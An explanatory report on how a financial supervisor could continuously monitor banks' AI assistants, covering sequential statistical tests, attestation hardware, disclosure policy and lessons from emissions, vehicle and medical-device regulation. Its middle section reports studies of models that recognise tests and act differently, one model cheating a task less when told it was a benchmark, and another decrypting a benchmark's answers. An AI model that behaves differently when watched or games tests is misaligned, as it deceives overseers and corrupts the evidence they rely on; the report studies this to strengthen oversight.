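An ordinary statistical test assumes that the supervisor decides in advance how many items to run. Continuous monitoring encourages people to check the result after every reply and stop when it looks bad. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary test this way is certain to find a "significant" fault eventually, even in a faultless system.

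Sequential tests avoid this problem, and one way to understand them is as a bet. The supervisor starts with one imaginary dollar and bets on each reply that the assistant violates its limit. The odds make the game fair if the assistant is exactly at the limit, and unfavourable to the supervisor if the assistant is below it. A lucky gambler can still win for a while, but Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, restricts how often that can happen:

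probability that the money ever reaches 1/α ≤ α

With α at 5 per cent, the threshold is $20. If the assistant complies with its limit, the chance that the supervisor's dollar ever grows to $20 is at most 5 per cent, whether the supervisor checks monthly or after every reply.

Suppose the limit is a violation rate of 2 per cent, and the supervisor wants to detect a harmful rate of 5 per cent. Each violation multiplies the money by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, because a violation is 2.5 times as likely at the harmful rate as at the limit. Each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.969. At a rate of 2 per cent, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2.5 + 0.98 × 0.969, which is 1, so the bet is fair. Ten violations in 200 replies would turn one dollar into about 26 dollars and raise an alert. Four violations would leave about 9 cents.

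The average growth per item determines how long detection takes. At a true rate of 5 per cent, the logarithm of the money grows by 0.05 × ln 2.5 + 0.95 × ln 0.969, or about 0.0163 per item. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the test needs about 184 items on average. The actual average is slightly higher because the last violation usually takes the money above the threshold.

With a threshold of 20, the supervisor should expect at most 200 false alarms from 4,000 tests over the whole life of the programme, whereas ordinary tests produce 200 every week. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 per cent, the supervisor can multiply the threshold by 4,000, to 80,000. A threshold of 800 is a compromise that allows about five in total.

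| True violation rate | Items to reach 20 | Items to reach 800 | Items to reach 80,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | About 440 | About 980 | About 1,660 |
| 5% | About 184 | About 410 | About 690 |
| 10% | About 47 | About 105 | About 177 |

The highest threshold is 4,000 times the lowest but requires less than four times as many items, because the evidence multiplies as items accumulate. At 200 items a week, a supervisor would typically detect a 5 per cent rate in the first week with the lowest threshold and in the fourth week with the highest.

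This version of the test is poor at detecting small violations. At a true rate of 3 per cent, which is over the limit, the money shrinks on average and may never reach the threshold. The supervisor can instead split its dollar among bets against several harmful rates, such as 3, 5 and 10 per cent, and track the total. *The Price of Peeking* (2026), which uses these methods to look for leaks from cryptographic devices, notes that evidence from several such tests can be combined by averaging.

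A long good record also makes the test slower to detect a later decline. After 1,000 items at a violation rate of 1 per cent, the dollar has typically shrunk to less than a billionth of its starting value. If the assistant then got worse, the test would need about 1,300 items at the 5 per cent rate just to get back to one dollar. Zhou and colleagues describe versions of the test that search for the point at which behaviour changed. A simpler remedy is to divide the dollar into 52 parts and start a new bet with one part each week. The bet that starts when the assistant gets worse has no earlier losses to recover, but its smaller stake raises the average number of items needed to reach the strictest threshold from about 690 to about 940.

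The items must also be a fresh random sample, because repeated failures on the same items would keep increasing the money without revealing anything about other questions. Adding 500 items for each of the ten properties would cost about $75,000 at the earlier rate. The limit must also allow for the judge's false flags.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) adapts betting to the case of a regulator that has approved a model and can only send it questions. The test compares the current model's scores with the approved version's, and a small neural network learns from past scores how to bet. The regulator can set a tolerance so that small changes do not raise an alert. In an experiment on toxic language, the researchers retrained three small models to remove their safety training. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered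 versions almost 80 per cent of the time within 2,000 samples. False alarms stayed below 5 per cent for all three models.

Supervisors do not seem to use these methods yet. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) noted in April that nobody had used them to judge evidence for AI governance. The mathematics is well established, but no one has shown how the methods perform with hundreds of assistants, imperfect judges and test items that are hard to replace.

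### From an alert to a confirmed finding

Suppose the software raises an alert that one bank's assistant has stopped mentioning the early repayment fee. The supervisor should first rule out a fault in its own equipment, which is quick and needs no contact with the bank. A failed login, an edited test item or an update to the judge can look like bad advice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared successive versions of models that grade essays and found that updates changed the grading noticeably. One update to Claude Sonnet improved its agreement with the reference grades, and the next reduced it by more. To check for such a change, the supervisor can have the current judge rescore last month's saved replies. If those scores have dropped too, the judge has changed. Scoring a few fixed replies every day would reveal this sooner. In the essay study, such a check detected within hours that a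 provider had restricted an older model.

If the judge is stable, the supervisor re-tests the assistant with new items, and specialists read a sample of the replies to establish whether customers are getting worse advice. To find out who caused any decline, the supervisor compares the assistant with the underlying model, which it can test directly, and with the assistants of other banks that use the same model.

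| Same model, questioned directly | Other banks using the model | Likely cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | Unchanged | The bank changed its instructions, documents or filter |
| Changed | Also worse | The provider changed the model |
| Changed | Unchanged | The provider's change conflicts with something in this bank's set-up |
| Unchanged | Also worse | The banks share a host or software supplier, or the direct test missed the change |

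*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) describes asking Grok 4 to assess a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science, both on its website and through the interface for software developers. In October 2025, the website's scores ranged from 10 to 92. Two weeks later they ranged from 70 to 75, while the average through the developer interface was 24.8 both times. xAI had documented no change. The model itself was therefore probably the same, and something in the website's set-up had changed, perhaps the instructions.

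With a dedicated test interface, the supervisor can check the cause more directly by testing the old and new models with both the bank's old and new instructions. Suppose the old model with the old instructions had a violation rate of 2 per cent. If the new model with the old instructions has a rate of 5 per cent, and the old model with the new instructions stays at 2 per cent, the provider's change is the cause. If the rate rises only when both are new, neither change alone explains the increase. The supervisor has to run these tests before the provider retires the old model.

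The supervisor then asks the bank what it changed and when, and compares those dates with when the bad replies began. Facchini advises firms to record which model answered each request. A bank that keeps this record can show whether the fault began on the day the provider switched models. A supervisor with legal powers may also get answers from providers that ignored or refused researchers.

A confirmed finding should include the violation rate with its margin of error, the dates, the number of items, the result of the re-test and the likely cause. Formal proceedings can start on the basis of that finding, with a different authority if the fault lies in the model. The supervisor can contact the bank before settling the cause. Once the re-test and the specialists confirm that the assistant is leaving out the fee, the bank can restore its old instructions or add the fee to every loan quotation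 while the investigation continues.

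## When a system or a firm behaves differently under test

A supervisor tests the banks' assistants to find out how they treat customers. Even with good test items and a good judge, the scores can mislead the supervisor in three ways. The model may recognise a test and answer differently, without anyone at the bank or the provider intending it. The firm may recognise the supervisor and connect it to a better system than customers get. Or the firm may learn the test items and tune its product to pass them without improving the rest of its advice.

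### Volkswagen's emissions software

Car regulators faced the same problem a decade ago. They tested new cars in a laboratory, running each one on rollers through a fixed programme of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the test and ran the pollution controls fully only during testing.

In a study published in 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working for the nonprofit International Council on Clean Transportation, loaded portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on public roads. The two Volkswagens had passed in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit, so the instruments and the roads were unlikely to be the cause of the Volkswagens' high readings.

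Volkswagen offered technical explanations and a recall, but California's regulator found that the recalled cars still polluted too much. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval for its 2016 diesel cars. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

More laboratory tests would only have produced the same wrong result. For an AI supervisor, the equivalent of testing a car on the road is using an ordinary customer's account or examining records of real conversations. A gap between test and use is harder to interpret for an assistant than for a car, because it may arise innocently from customers asking different questions from testers.

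### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use, using 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Given one of each at random, the models rated the evaluation as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The newest model did best in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families. Because the researchers asked the models directly, they treat these figures as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided the model answers honestly.

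OpenAI's own tests were even easier to recognise. Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 per cent of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.38 per cent of real ChatGPT conversations. Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost no awareness of being tested until early this year, but came close to American ones within a few months.

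A model's ability to recognise a test matters to a supervisor only if the model then behaves differently, and the evidence on that is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57 against 53 per cent). The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

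Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared how six models responded to warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in comparable real work, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured shifted the results substantially, and giving it an incorrect objective shifted them substantially in the opposite direction. The two studies may be compatible, because peralice's line also hinted at what the test was about.

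A supervisor therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score. Providers' reports don't yet provide a better correction. Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.2 links awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 per cent of audit transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. But as cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the report gives little or no estimate of how much the choices changed, or in which direction.

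Reading a model's stated reasoning only partly helps to establish whether it has noticed a test. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers counted how often the model mentioned being tested, and on most of their safety tests the rate was about the same as in real traffic. They caution that a model may notice a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution. In all six models it examined, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts.

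### Firms that give the tester a different system

The published evidence of model substitution in AI concerns resellers and public rankings, not regulators. *Real Money, Fake Models* examined 17 unofficial resellers and documented substituted models, reduced abilities and changed safety behaviour. Resellers have a financial motive because they can charge for an expensive model and send some requests to a cheap one.

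Partial substitution is harder to detect. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) simulated resellers that replaced a share of one model's replies with another's. When Anthropic's small Haiku model supplied a quarter of the replies sold as coming from its large Opus model, the paper's test raised a flag every time. When the substitute was a model called Luna, the test raised a flag 54.2 per cent of the time if Luna supplied a quarter of the replies and 99.5 per cent of the time if it supplied half. The test never raised a flag when it compared the official service with itself.

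Such tests, like the methods for detecting ordinary model changes, can only examine the replies the tester receives. If a firm recognises the supervisor's account and uses the genuine model to answer its queries, the replies will pass.

In April 2025, Meta came closer to giving a tester special treatment. It entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a site that ranks models by people's votes on anonymous replies. That version, which Meta had customised for conversation and described as experimental, came second. The public version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it.

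Some differences are open and deliberate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered about 8 per cent of the tasks, mostly science questions, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis evaluated Claude Fable 5. Artificial Analysis included those answers in the score. Another tester, Vals AI, published one set of scores that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure. Before alleging deception, a supervisor should ask which requests the AI firm routes to other models and why.

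### Firms that tune their product to the test

Meta's entry was also tuned to a known test, although it is hard to predict how people will vote on each question. Fixed test items are easier to prepare for. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote about 1,200 new school arithmetic problems to match a well-known public set. Some models did up to 8 per cent worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

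A lower score on new questions than on public ones doesn't prove that a firm meant to game the test, since public questions can enter training data by accident. Either way, the public score no longer predicts how the model handles questions it hasn't seen. Tuning a model to a tested topic, rather than to specific questions, can help customers. They benefit, for example, if a bank learns that the supervisor tests for missing fee warnings and fixes the problem in every conversation.

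### Tests that resemble real traffic

The best evidence that models are less likely to recognize realistic tests comes from Williams and colleagues, who replayed conversations to a model. On three measures of awareness, the replayed conversations scored within a factor of 2.6 of real traffic. On the measure where the model had to spot tests, traditional evaluations scored at least 18 times as high as real traffic.

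Outsiders have less realistic material to test with. The OpenAI team also replayed WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Estimates of misbehaviour based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, though they still predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time. Replaying an agent's work is harder because the tester has to imitate the files and services the agent used. OpenAI had one model simulate these and another guess which of two runs was real. When the simulator had access to the original run, the code and past records, most of which only the firm has, the second model mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to chance. Without that material, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

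To replay a conversation with a bank's AI assistant, a supervisor has to insert the assistant's earlier replies, but the customer interface only accepts new messages. The supervisor would need a dedicated interface, and the bank would then know which messages came from the supervisor.

A supervisor using the ordinary interface can still write test items that look like customers' messages and check how convincing they are. The software that Li and colleagues released works with any test written for Inspect, the UK institute's free framework. The supervisor could mix its items with real messages, ask several models which are tests, and rewrite the test items they identify. The real conversations should come from the same family of models as the one under test, because 11.25 per cent of the variation in the study's scores for deployment transcripts depended on which model had written the replies.

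Some tests can't be made to look ordinary. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the risks it covers arise only in high-stakes tasks that firms probably don't yet give to AI, so a model could reasonably suspect a test whatever the setting. A test that asks about merging two loans, for example, is easier to disguise as ordinary use.

### Undisclosed accounts and usage logs

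With undisclosed accounts, the supervisor gets the same system that customers get, but the accounts have to behave like customers' accounts. If a typical customer asks five questions a week, the supervisor would need 400 accounts at each bank, or 160,000 in all, to send all 2,000 weekly items without standing out. Banks must check their customers' identities, so the supervisor would also need legal permission to use invented identities.

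A small hidden sample is more realistic. The supervisor could hold five accounts at each bank, 2,000 in total, and send each bank 25 questions a week, which would yield 100 replies per bank every four weeks. Suppose the same kinds of question reveal faults in 2 per cent of replies in the declared test and 10 per cent in the hidden one. The gap of 8 points is larger than its margin of error of about 6 points. If the hidden rate were 5 per cent, the supervisor couldn't distinguish the gap from chance without several more months of data. Hidden accounts also don't help against a model that recognises a test from its wording.

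Usage logs cover many more conversations than the test does, and a bank can't control what real customers ask. The supervisor can compare fault rates in the logs and the test topic by topic, so that harder test questions don't create a gap by themselves. This comparison is weaker because the bank supplies the logs.

The supervisor can use the hidden accounts to partly check whether a bank's logs are complete, because it knows which conversations took place on them. If a bank left out a random 10 per cent of its logs, the chance that 50 hidden conversations would all be present would be about 0.5 per cent. A bank that removed only the conversations that went badly could still escape detection, unless some of the hidden ones had gone badly too.

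### Rotating sealed items

The supervisor can keep its test items secret until it uses them, but every item sent through a bank's interface reaches the bank's servers. The European Commission can have a provider's logging switched off when it evaluates a model, but that power wouldn't apply to the bank's assistant. A cautious supervisor would assume that a bank may know any item sent to it in a declared test.

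At the earlier rate for writing items, replacing all 2,000 four times a year would cost 120,000 dollars. Replacing items also helps show whether a system has been tuned to the old ones. Suppose one assistant fails 2 per cent of 200 old items and 8 per cent of 200 new ones. The 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The new items could be harder, which the regulator can check by looking at the other 399 assistants. If their failure rates rose by about as much, harder items are the likely cause.

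Replacing all the test items at once would make this quarter's scores hard to compare with last quarter's. Replacing half at a time leaves shared items for the comparison. Tests of a model's identity can use fresh questions too. *KBF* (2026) generates harmless-looking factual questions from the official service and keeps those the model answers consistently, including those it consistently gets wrong. When a reseller learns the questions, the auditor can generate more.

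### Attestation through secure hardware

Attestation provides evidence of which model and which test a computer ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure for a provider that won't reveal its weights and an auditor that won't reveal its questions. The procedure uses a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the machine's owner can't read it.

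1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test. The basic software for the protected environment is public, so anyone can inspect it and calculate its hash, or fingerprint.
2. The protected environment starts up and creates an encryption key. The chip signs a report containing the hash of the loaded software and the public part of the key. It signs with a secret that nobody can extract from it.
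3. The provider and the auditor check the signature and the hash. The provider then encrypts its weights, and the auditor its test code and questions, so that only this environment can open them.
4. The environment decrypts both, calculates their hashes, runs the test and produces one overall result.
5. The chip signs a statement that links the model's hash, the test's hash and the result, and the environment publishes it in a public log.
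6. When a customer later sends a question, a protected environment loads the model and stops if its hash differs from the one in the log. The customer receives the reply with a signed statement that the tested model produced it.

The last step is the one that matters for continuous monitoring. Without it, a provider could have one model tested and serve another.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's servers, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 2.2 times as much as the same processors without protection and about 48 times as much as a graphics chip, the usual hardware for language models, which cost $0.12. The paper's summary gives 21.7 times, which matches the comparison between unprotected processors and the graphics chip. The prototype was also about 100 times slower than the graphics chip.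 Testing one model on the supervisor's 2,000 items, at 1,500 tokens each, would cost $174 instead of $3.60. Model size was a bigger obstacle than price, because the protected memory was too small for leading models.

Newer chips remove much of this penalty. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics chip, both with built-in protection, to supervise AI agents before release. One model reads the user's request and lists the actions the agent should take. A monitoring program compares each action with the list before the agent carries it out, blocks any that don't match, and records the decision. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so removing or reordering a record changes the final hash. The chip signs that final hash once per run, and regulators in several countries can check it without having to trust one another.

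With all the checks switched on, KNOX added at most 0.42 per cent to the running time, and the hardware signature took about 4 milliseconds. These figures exclude the overhead of the protected environment, which Duddu and colleagues put at under 7 per cent from earlier benchmarks. They tested models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, and the agents' tools returned placeholder responses, so the overhead for a leading model in a live service is still unknown.

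### What attestation proves

An attested result proves that a model with a certain hash took a test with a certain hash and received a certain score, but not that the test is any good. KNOX, for example, uses an automated judge to apply privacy law, and the hardware signs the record in the same way whether the judge is right or wrong. The judge blocked every unlawful disclosure by agents built on two of the three models, but only 81.8 per cent of those by agents built on Google's Gemma. It also blocked between 4 and 10 per cent of lawful disclosures.

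Attestation is therefore strong evidence against substitution but much weaker evidence against the other two problems. A model can recognise a test inside a protected environment as easily as outside it. The encryption hides the questions from the provider during the test, which makes tuning harder, but it can't rule out that the provider obtained them earlier.

For the bank's assistant, the hash must also cover the bank's instructions, documents and filter. If the bank attests only the model, it could change the instructions the next day and every signature would still be valid. Specialists need to read some failed replies, so a supervisor may want more than the single score that leaves the environment, but each reply released reveals something about the question.

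Everyone involved has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Duddu and colleagues exclude attacks by someone with physical access to the machine, although researchers have recently extracted secrets from protected environments by inserting equipment between the processor and its memory. This exclusion is serious because the firm under test usually owns or rents the machine. Timing and other indirect signals can also leak information. Running the test at a data centre that neither side controls would reduce the risk of tampering.

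### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof can provide similar evidence without requiring the regulator to trust a chip maker. The provider first publishes a commitment to its weights, a fingerprint that ties it to those weights without revealing them. When the regulator sends a question, the provider runs the model and expresses the calculation as a very long set of equations. It then generates a proof that weights matching the commitment satisfy the equations and produce the model's reply. The regulator's software can check the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the calculation, and a false proof has only a negligible chance of passing.

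Schnabl and colleagues describe such methods as orders of magnitude slower than their own. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that proof time and memory depend on the model's design, the length of the text and how the software represents numbers. In 2024, the developers of a system called zkLLM reported a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 2,000 test items would take 500 hours on one machine.

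In the standard arrangement, the provider sees the regulator's questions because it must run the model on them. Secure hardware can hide both the weights from the regulator and the questions from the provider. Zero-knowledge proofs are better suited to occasional checks, such as when a bank and a provider disagree about which model gave a harmful reply.

### What the supervisor can publish

Banks and the public need to see enough of the test to challenge it, but a firm that sees all of it can prepare for it. Volkswagen's engineers, for example, knew the laboratory test programme second by second. It is easier to resolve this conflict by deciding how much to disclose for each part of the test separately.

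| Part of the test | Publish | Keep sealed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Code | The test framework, statistical software and build instructions | Login details and anything that identifies hidden accounts |
| Method | Properties measured, number of items, limits and re-test procedure | Dates of hidden tests and the banks chosen for them |
| Scoring rules | The legal duty, what counts as a breach, worked examples, the judge's error rates | The judge's exact instructions and model while in use |
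| Test items | A sample of retired items and a hash of the current set | All current items |
| Results | Scores for each property with margins of error | Replies to items still in use |

Code and method can be almost entirely public, since a bank that tunes its assistant to a topic helps its customers.

It is harder to decide how much to disclose about the scoring rules. A bank is entitled to know what the law requires and how the supervisor interprets it. But if it had a working copy of the automated judge, it could reword its replies until they passed without improving the advice. If the bank disputes a finding, the supervisor can show it the replies, the judge's verdicts and the specialists' labels.

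Regulators should keep test items secret while they are in use, and light encryption on a public website isn't enough. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers. Other answers had leaked onto the web through academic papers and blog posts.

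The supervisor can publish a hash of the full test set before testing begins, so that it can later show it didn't change the items to suit a result. It should add a long random string to the set before hashing it, so that nobody can confirm a guess at the contents. When it retires the set, it can let an independent reviewer check the items against the hash.

Publishing even retired test items carries a risk, because models trained on them may learn to recognise the supervisor's style. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train*, Cam (2026) proposes that AI companies filter details of specific evaluations out of their training data, but acknowledges that the case rests largely on intuition and conceptual argument. Filtering would also depend on the companies under supervision, and a model with web access could still look the details up. Publishing a sample of retired items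 and changing the templates for new ones is safer than publishing everything.

The supervisor can publish scores soon after each round, since a failure rate for fee warnings doesn't reveal the test questions. A bank that has to correct a fault needs to see some of the failed replies, and the supervisor should retire the questions that produced them as soon as it shares them. If each question costs 15 dollars to replace, showing a bank 20 failures costs 300 dollars.

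## What existing monitoring schemes show

Regulators already collect regular data on chimneys, driverless cars, hospital software and hiring tools through the schemes below. Some of these schemes have found serious faults, while others have mainly produced documents. None of them sends test questions to hundreds of AI systems every week, as the bank supervisor in the example would.

| Scheme | Measurement | Who measures | Automation | What came of it |
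| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US power plants | Pollutants in the chimney | The plant, with outside checks | Almost complete | Hourly public records, and fixed penalties for excess pollution |
| US automated vehicles | Crashes with the system running | Makers and operators | Many cars transmit crash data; people write the reports | Investigations, recalls and penalties |
| AI medical devices in US hospitals | Performance after sale | A nonprofit and volunteer hospitals | Still in development | No results yet |
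| Prescription renewals in Utah | Agreement between an AI system and doctors | The company's own doctors | A model reviews every conversation; doctors check cases | Early figures, then an independent review |
| Hiring tools in New York City | Selection rates by sex and race | An auditor the employer hires | One calculation a year | Few published audits |
| AI in UK finance | Depends on the firm's system | The firm, with the regulator's help | Varies | Advice to the firms taking part |

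### Power plants

Large fossil-fuel power plants in the United States have measured their own pollution continuously since the mid-1990s, under rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). An instrument in the chimney measures sulphur dioxide at least every 15 minutes, and software turns the readings into hourly figures. The plant sends these figures to the EPA every quarter, and the EPA publishes them. The plant needs an allowance for every ton it emits and owes a penalty for each ton above its allowances. Congress set the penalty at 2,000 dollars per ton in 1990, and it rises with inflation. The EPA doesn't have to prove that the extra emissions harmed anyone.

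Because the plant runs the instrument, many of the rules deal with the instrument's accuracy. Every day the plant feeds it gas of a known concentration. If the reading is wrong by more than 5 per cent of the instrument's range, its data don't count until it passes again. Every quarter the plant repeats the check at three concentrations. Once or twice a year, testers, usually from an outside firm, sample the same chimney with separate equipment and compare at least nine runs. If the plant's monitor reads low by more than chance would explain, the plant must multiply its later readings by a correction factor:

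factor = 1 + (average shortfall / average reading of the plant's monitor)

If the monitor averages 400 parts per million and the testers' equipment averages 420, the correction factor is 1 + 20/400, or 1.05. A monitor that reads high gets no such correction, so the plant's operator has a reason to repair it.

For an AI supervisor, scoring a few fixed replies every day corresponds to testing with the known gas, and labels from specialists correspond to the second set of equipment. The comparison is imperfect because test gas has a certified concentration, while specialists can disagree about whether a reply is fair.

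The rules for missing data may be the most useful part to copy. When a monitor fails, the plant must fill the gap with a substitute value, which gets less favourable to the plant as the monitor's record worsens. For sulphur dioxide, "recent" in the table means the last 720 hours of valid readings.

| Share of operating hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | That average or the 90th percentile of recent readings, whichever is higher |
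| 90 to 95% | Up to 8 hours: the same average | That average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80 to 90% | Highest recent reading | Highest recent reading |
| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could produce | Highest concentration the plant could produce |

When missing emissions data are replaced with high estimates, a plant that often loses data may pay for pollution it never emitted. If a bank's logs go missing for a week, its supervisor could similarly enter the bank's worst weekly fault rate from the past year. The bank would then have little to gain from losing the logs of a bad week.

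Sulphur dioxide emissions from US power plants have fallen by more than 90 per cent since 1990, although cheap natural gas and other regulations contributed. Continuous monitoring has worked less well elsewhere. In 2018, Valerie Karplus and colleagues compared monitor readings from Chinese coal plants with satellite measurements after China tightened its emission limits. Plants facing the strictest new limits reported large reductions, but the satellite data did not confirm them. Continuous measurement alone therefore did not prevent false readings.

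A predictable schedule also seems to change behaviour. Many American monitors that measure an area's air quality used to run only every sixth day, on a published calendar. Using satellite data, the economist Eric Zou found in 2021 that pollution was about 1.6 per cent lower on the days they ran. The effect is small, but it supports keeping the dates of some tests secret.

### Automated vehicles

Since June 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required makers and operators to report certain crashes involving driver assistance, where a person must keep watching the road, or automated driving systems, which do the driving themselves. A crash counts if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it. In June 2025, NHTSA extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes.

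The figures in the first data release are easy to misread. The release listed 392 crashes involving driver assistance over about ten months, 273 of them in Teslas. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and they send crash data to the company automatically. Other makers often learn of a crash only when a customer or the police contact them, so a maker that collects less data can look safer. The reports also omit miles driven, so they can't be used alone to calculate crash rates.

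When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it noted that Tesla mostly received data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Airbags deploy in only about 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record. Despite these gaps in the data, the investigation had led to a recall of more than 2 million cars.

Because the order made crash reports mandatory, NHTSA could also punish a company for a misleading one. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car struck her, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, though the company had video of it, and would have misled the agency on their own. California suspended Cruise's permits that month, and the company recalled 950 vehicles. Cruise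 later paid NHTSA $1.5 million and admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

Crash reports don't cover dangerous driving that doesn't cause a crash. In autumn 2025, cameras on school buses in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo's self-driving cars illegally passing stopped buses at least 19 times. There was no collision, so Waymo had no crash to report. According to the school district, five of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated its software to fix the problem. NHTSA had already opened an investigation after a news report of a similar incident in Atlanta, and Waymo issued a recall in December. The bus cameras, which were installed to catch human drivers and belonged to neither Waymo nor its regulator, showed that the first fix had failed.

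The crash data can support a comparison with human drivers if enough other information is available, such as mileage. Waymo publishes its mileage, and in 2025 its researchers compared crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. The result depends on who did the work and on how they adjusted for human crashes that nobody reported to the police. Outsiders can check much of it because the crash reports are public, but they can't do this for a company that keeps its mileage secret.

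Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to monitor the safety of authorised self-driving vehicles and report on it every year. Firms must supply safety information, and withholding or falsifying it can be a crime. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so it is still unknown how well the law helps detect faults. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles require manufacturers to report to the authority that approved the vehicle, normally every year, and within a month for serious problems that need correcting. This is similar to the AI Act's requirement that providers monitor their own systems.

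China comes closest to a live connection. It requires electric vehicles to send data to monitoring platforms at least every 30 seconds, and every second during a serious alarm. Most of the data concern batteries, motors and position, so they are more useful for predicting a fire than for judging a lane change. In February 2025, China also told carmakers to file software updates with the authorities before sending them to vehicles, a kind of notice that no AI provider gives a bank supervisor.

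### AI devices in hospitals

Medical regulators have long relied on approval before sale. Harvey (2026), in *Sharp focus*, writes that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted more of their oversight of medical AI this year to tools already in real-world use. A tool that worked in one hospital may do worse in another with different patients and equipment, and the decline can go unnoticed for months.

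There is often little evidence about AI medical devices before they go on sale. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a registered trial, 12 had posted results, and three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome such as death, serious illness or quality of life. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and the main measure in 28 was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect sign of benefit.

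Most devices reach the American market through a route that requires "substantial equivalence" to an existing product, so a weakly tested device can be the basis for approving the next one. The count of trials probably misses some, because the search relied on links in the FDA's summaries. But even if it missed nine in ten outcome trials, only about 2 per cent of devices would have one.

A device without such a trial may still work well, and many tools that help read scans would be hard to link to a patient's survival. Abulibdeh and colleagues note that the FDA receives reports from manufacturers and keeps a database of adverse events. They cite an analysis of 950 AI devices in which 6 per cent had a recall, nearly half of them within a year of clearance. They also cite a study of a widely used sepsis warning tool from the records company Epic, which missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis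 while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients. Finding the missed cases required comparing the tool's alerts with patients' diagnoses.

The FDA has hired ECRI, a patient-safety nonprofit, to monitor how AI devices perform in use. ECRI (2026) announced the contract on 3 December. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a group of American hospitals will take part and that ECRI will analyse more than 12 months of data for public dashboards and evaluation reports. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices.

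Yesil describes a nationwide system that works in real time. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, described a more modest plan in November. According to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), he said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way of evaluating devices over time, but did not give a timetable or name any hospitals. If data collection starts only when recruitment ends in March 2027, a full year of data won't exist before March 2028.

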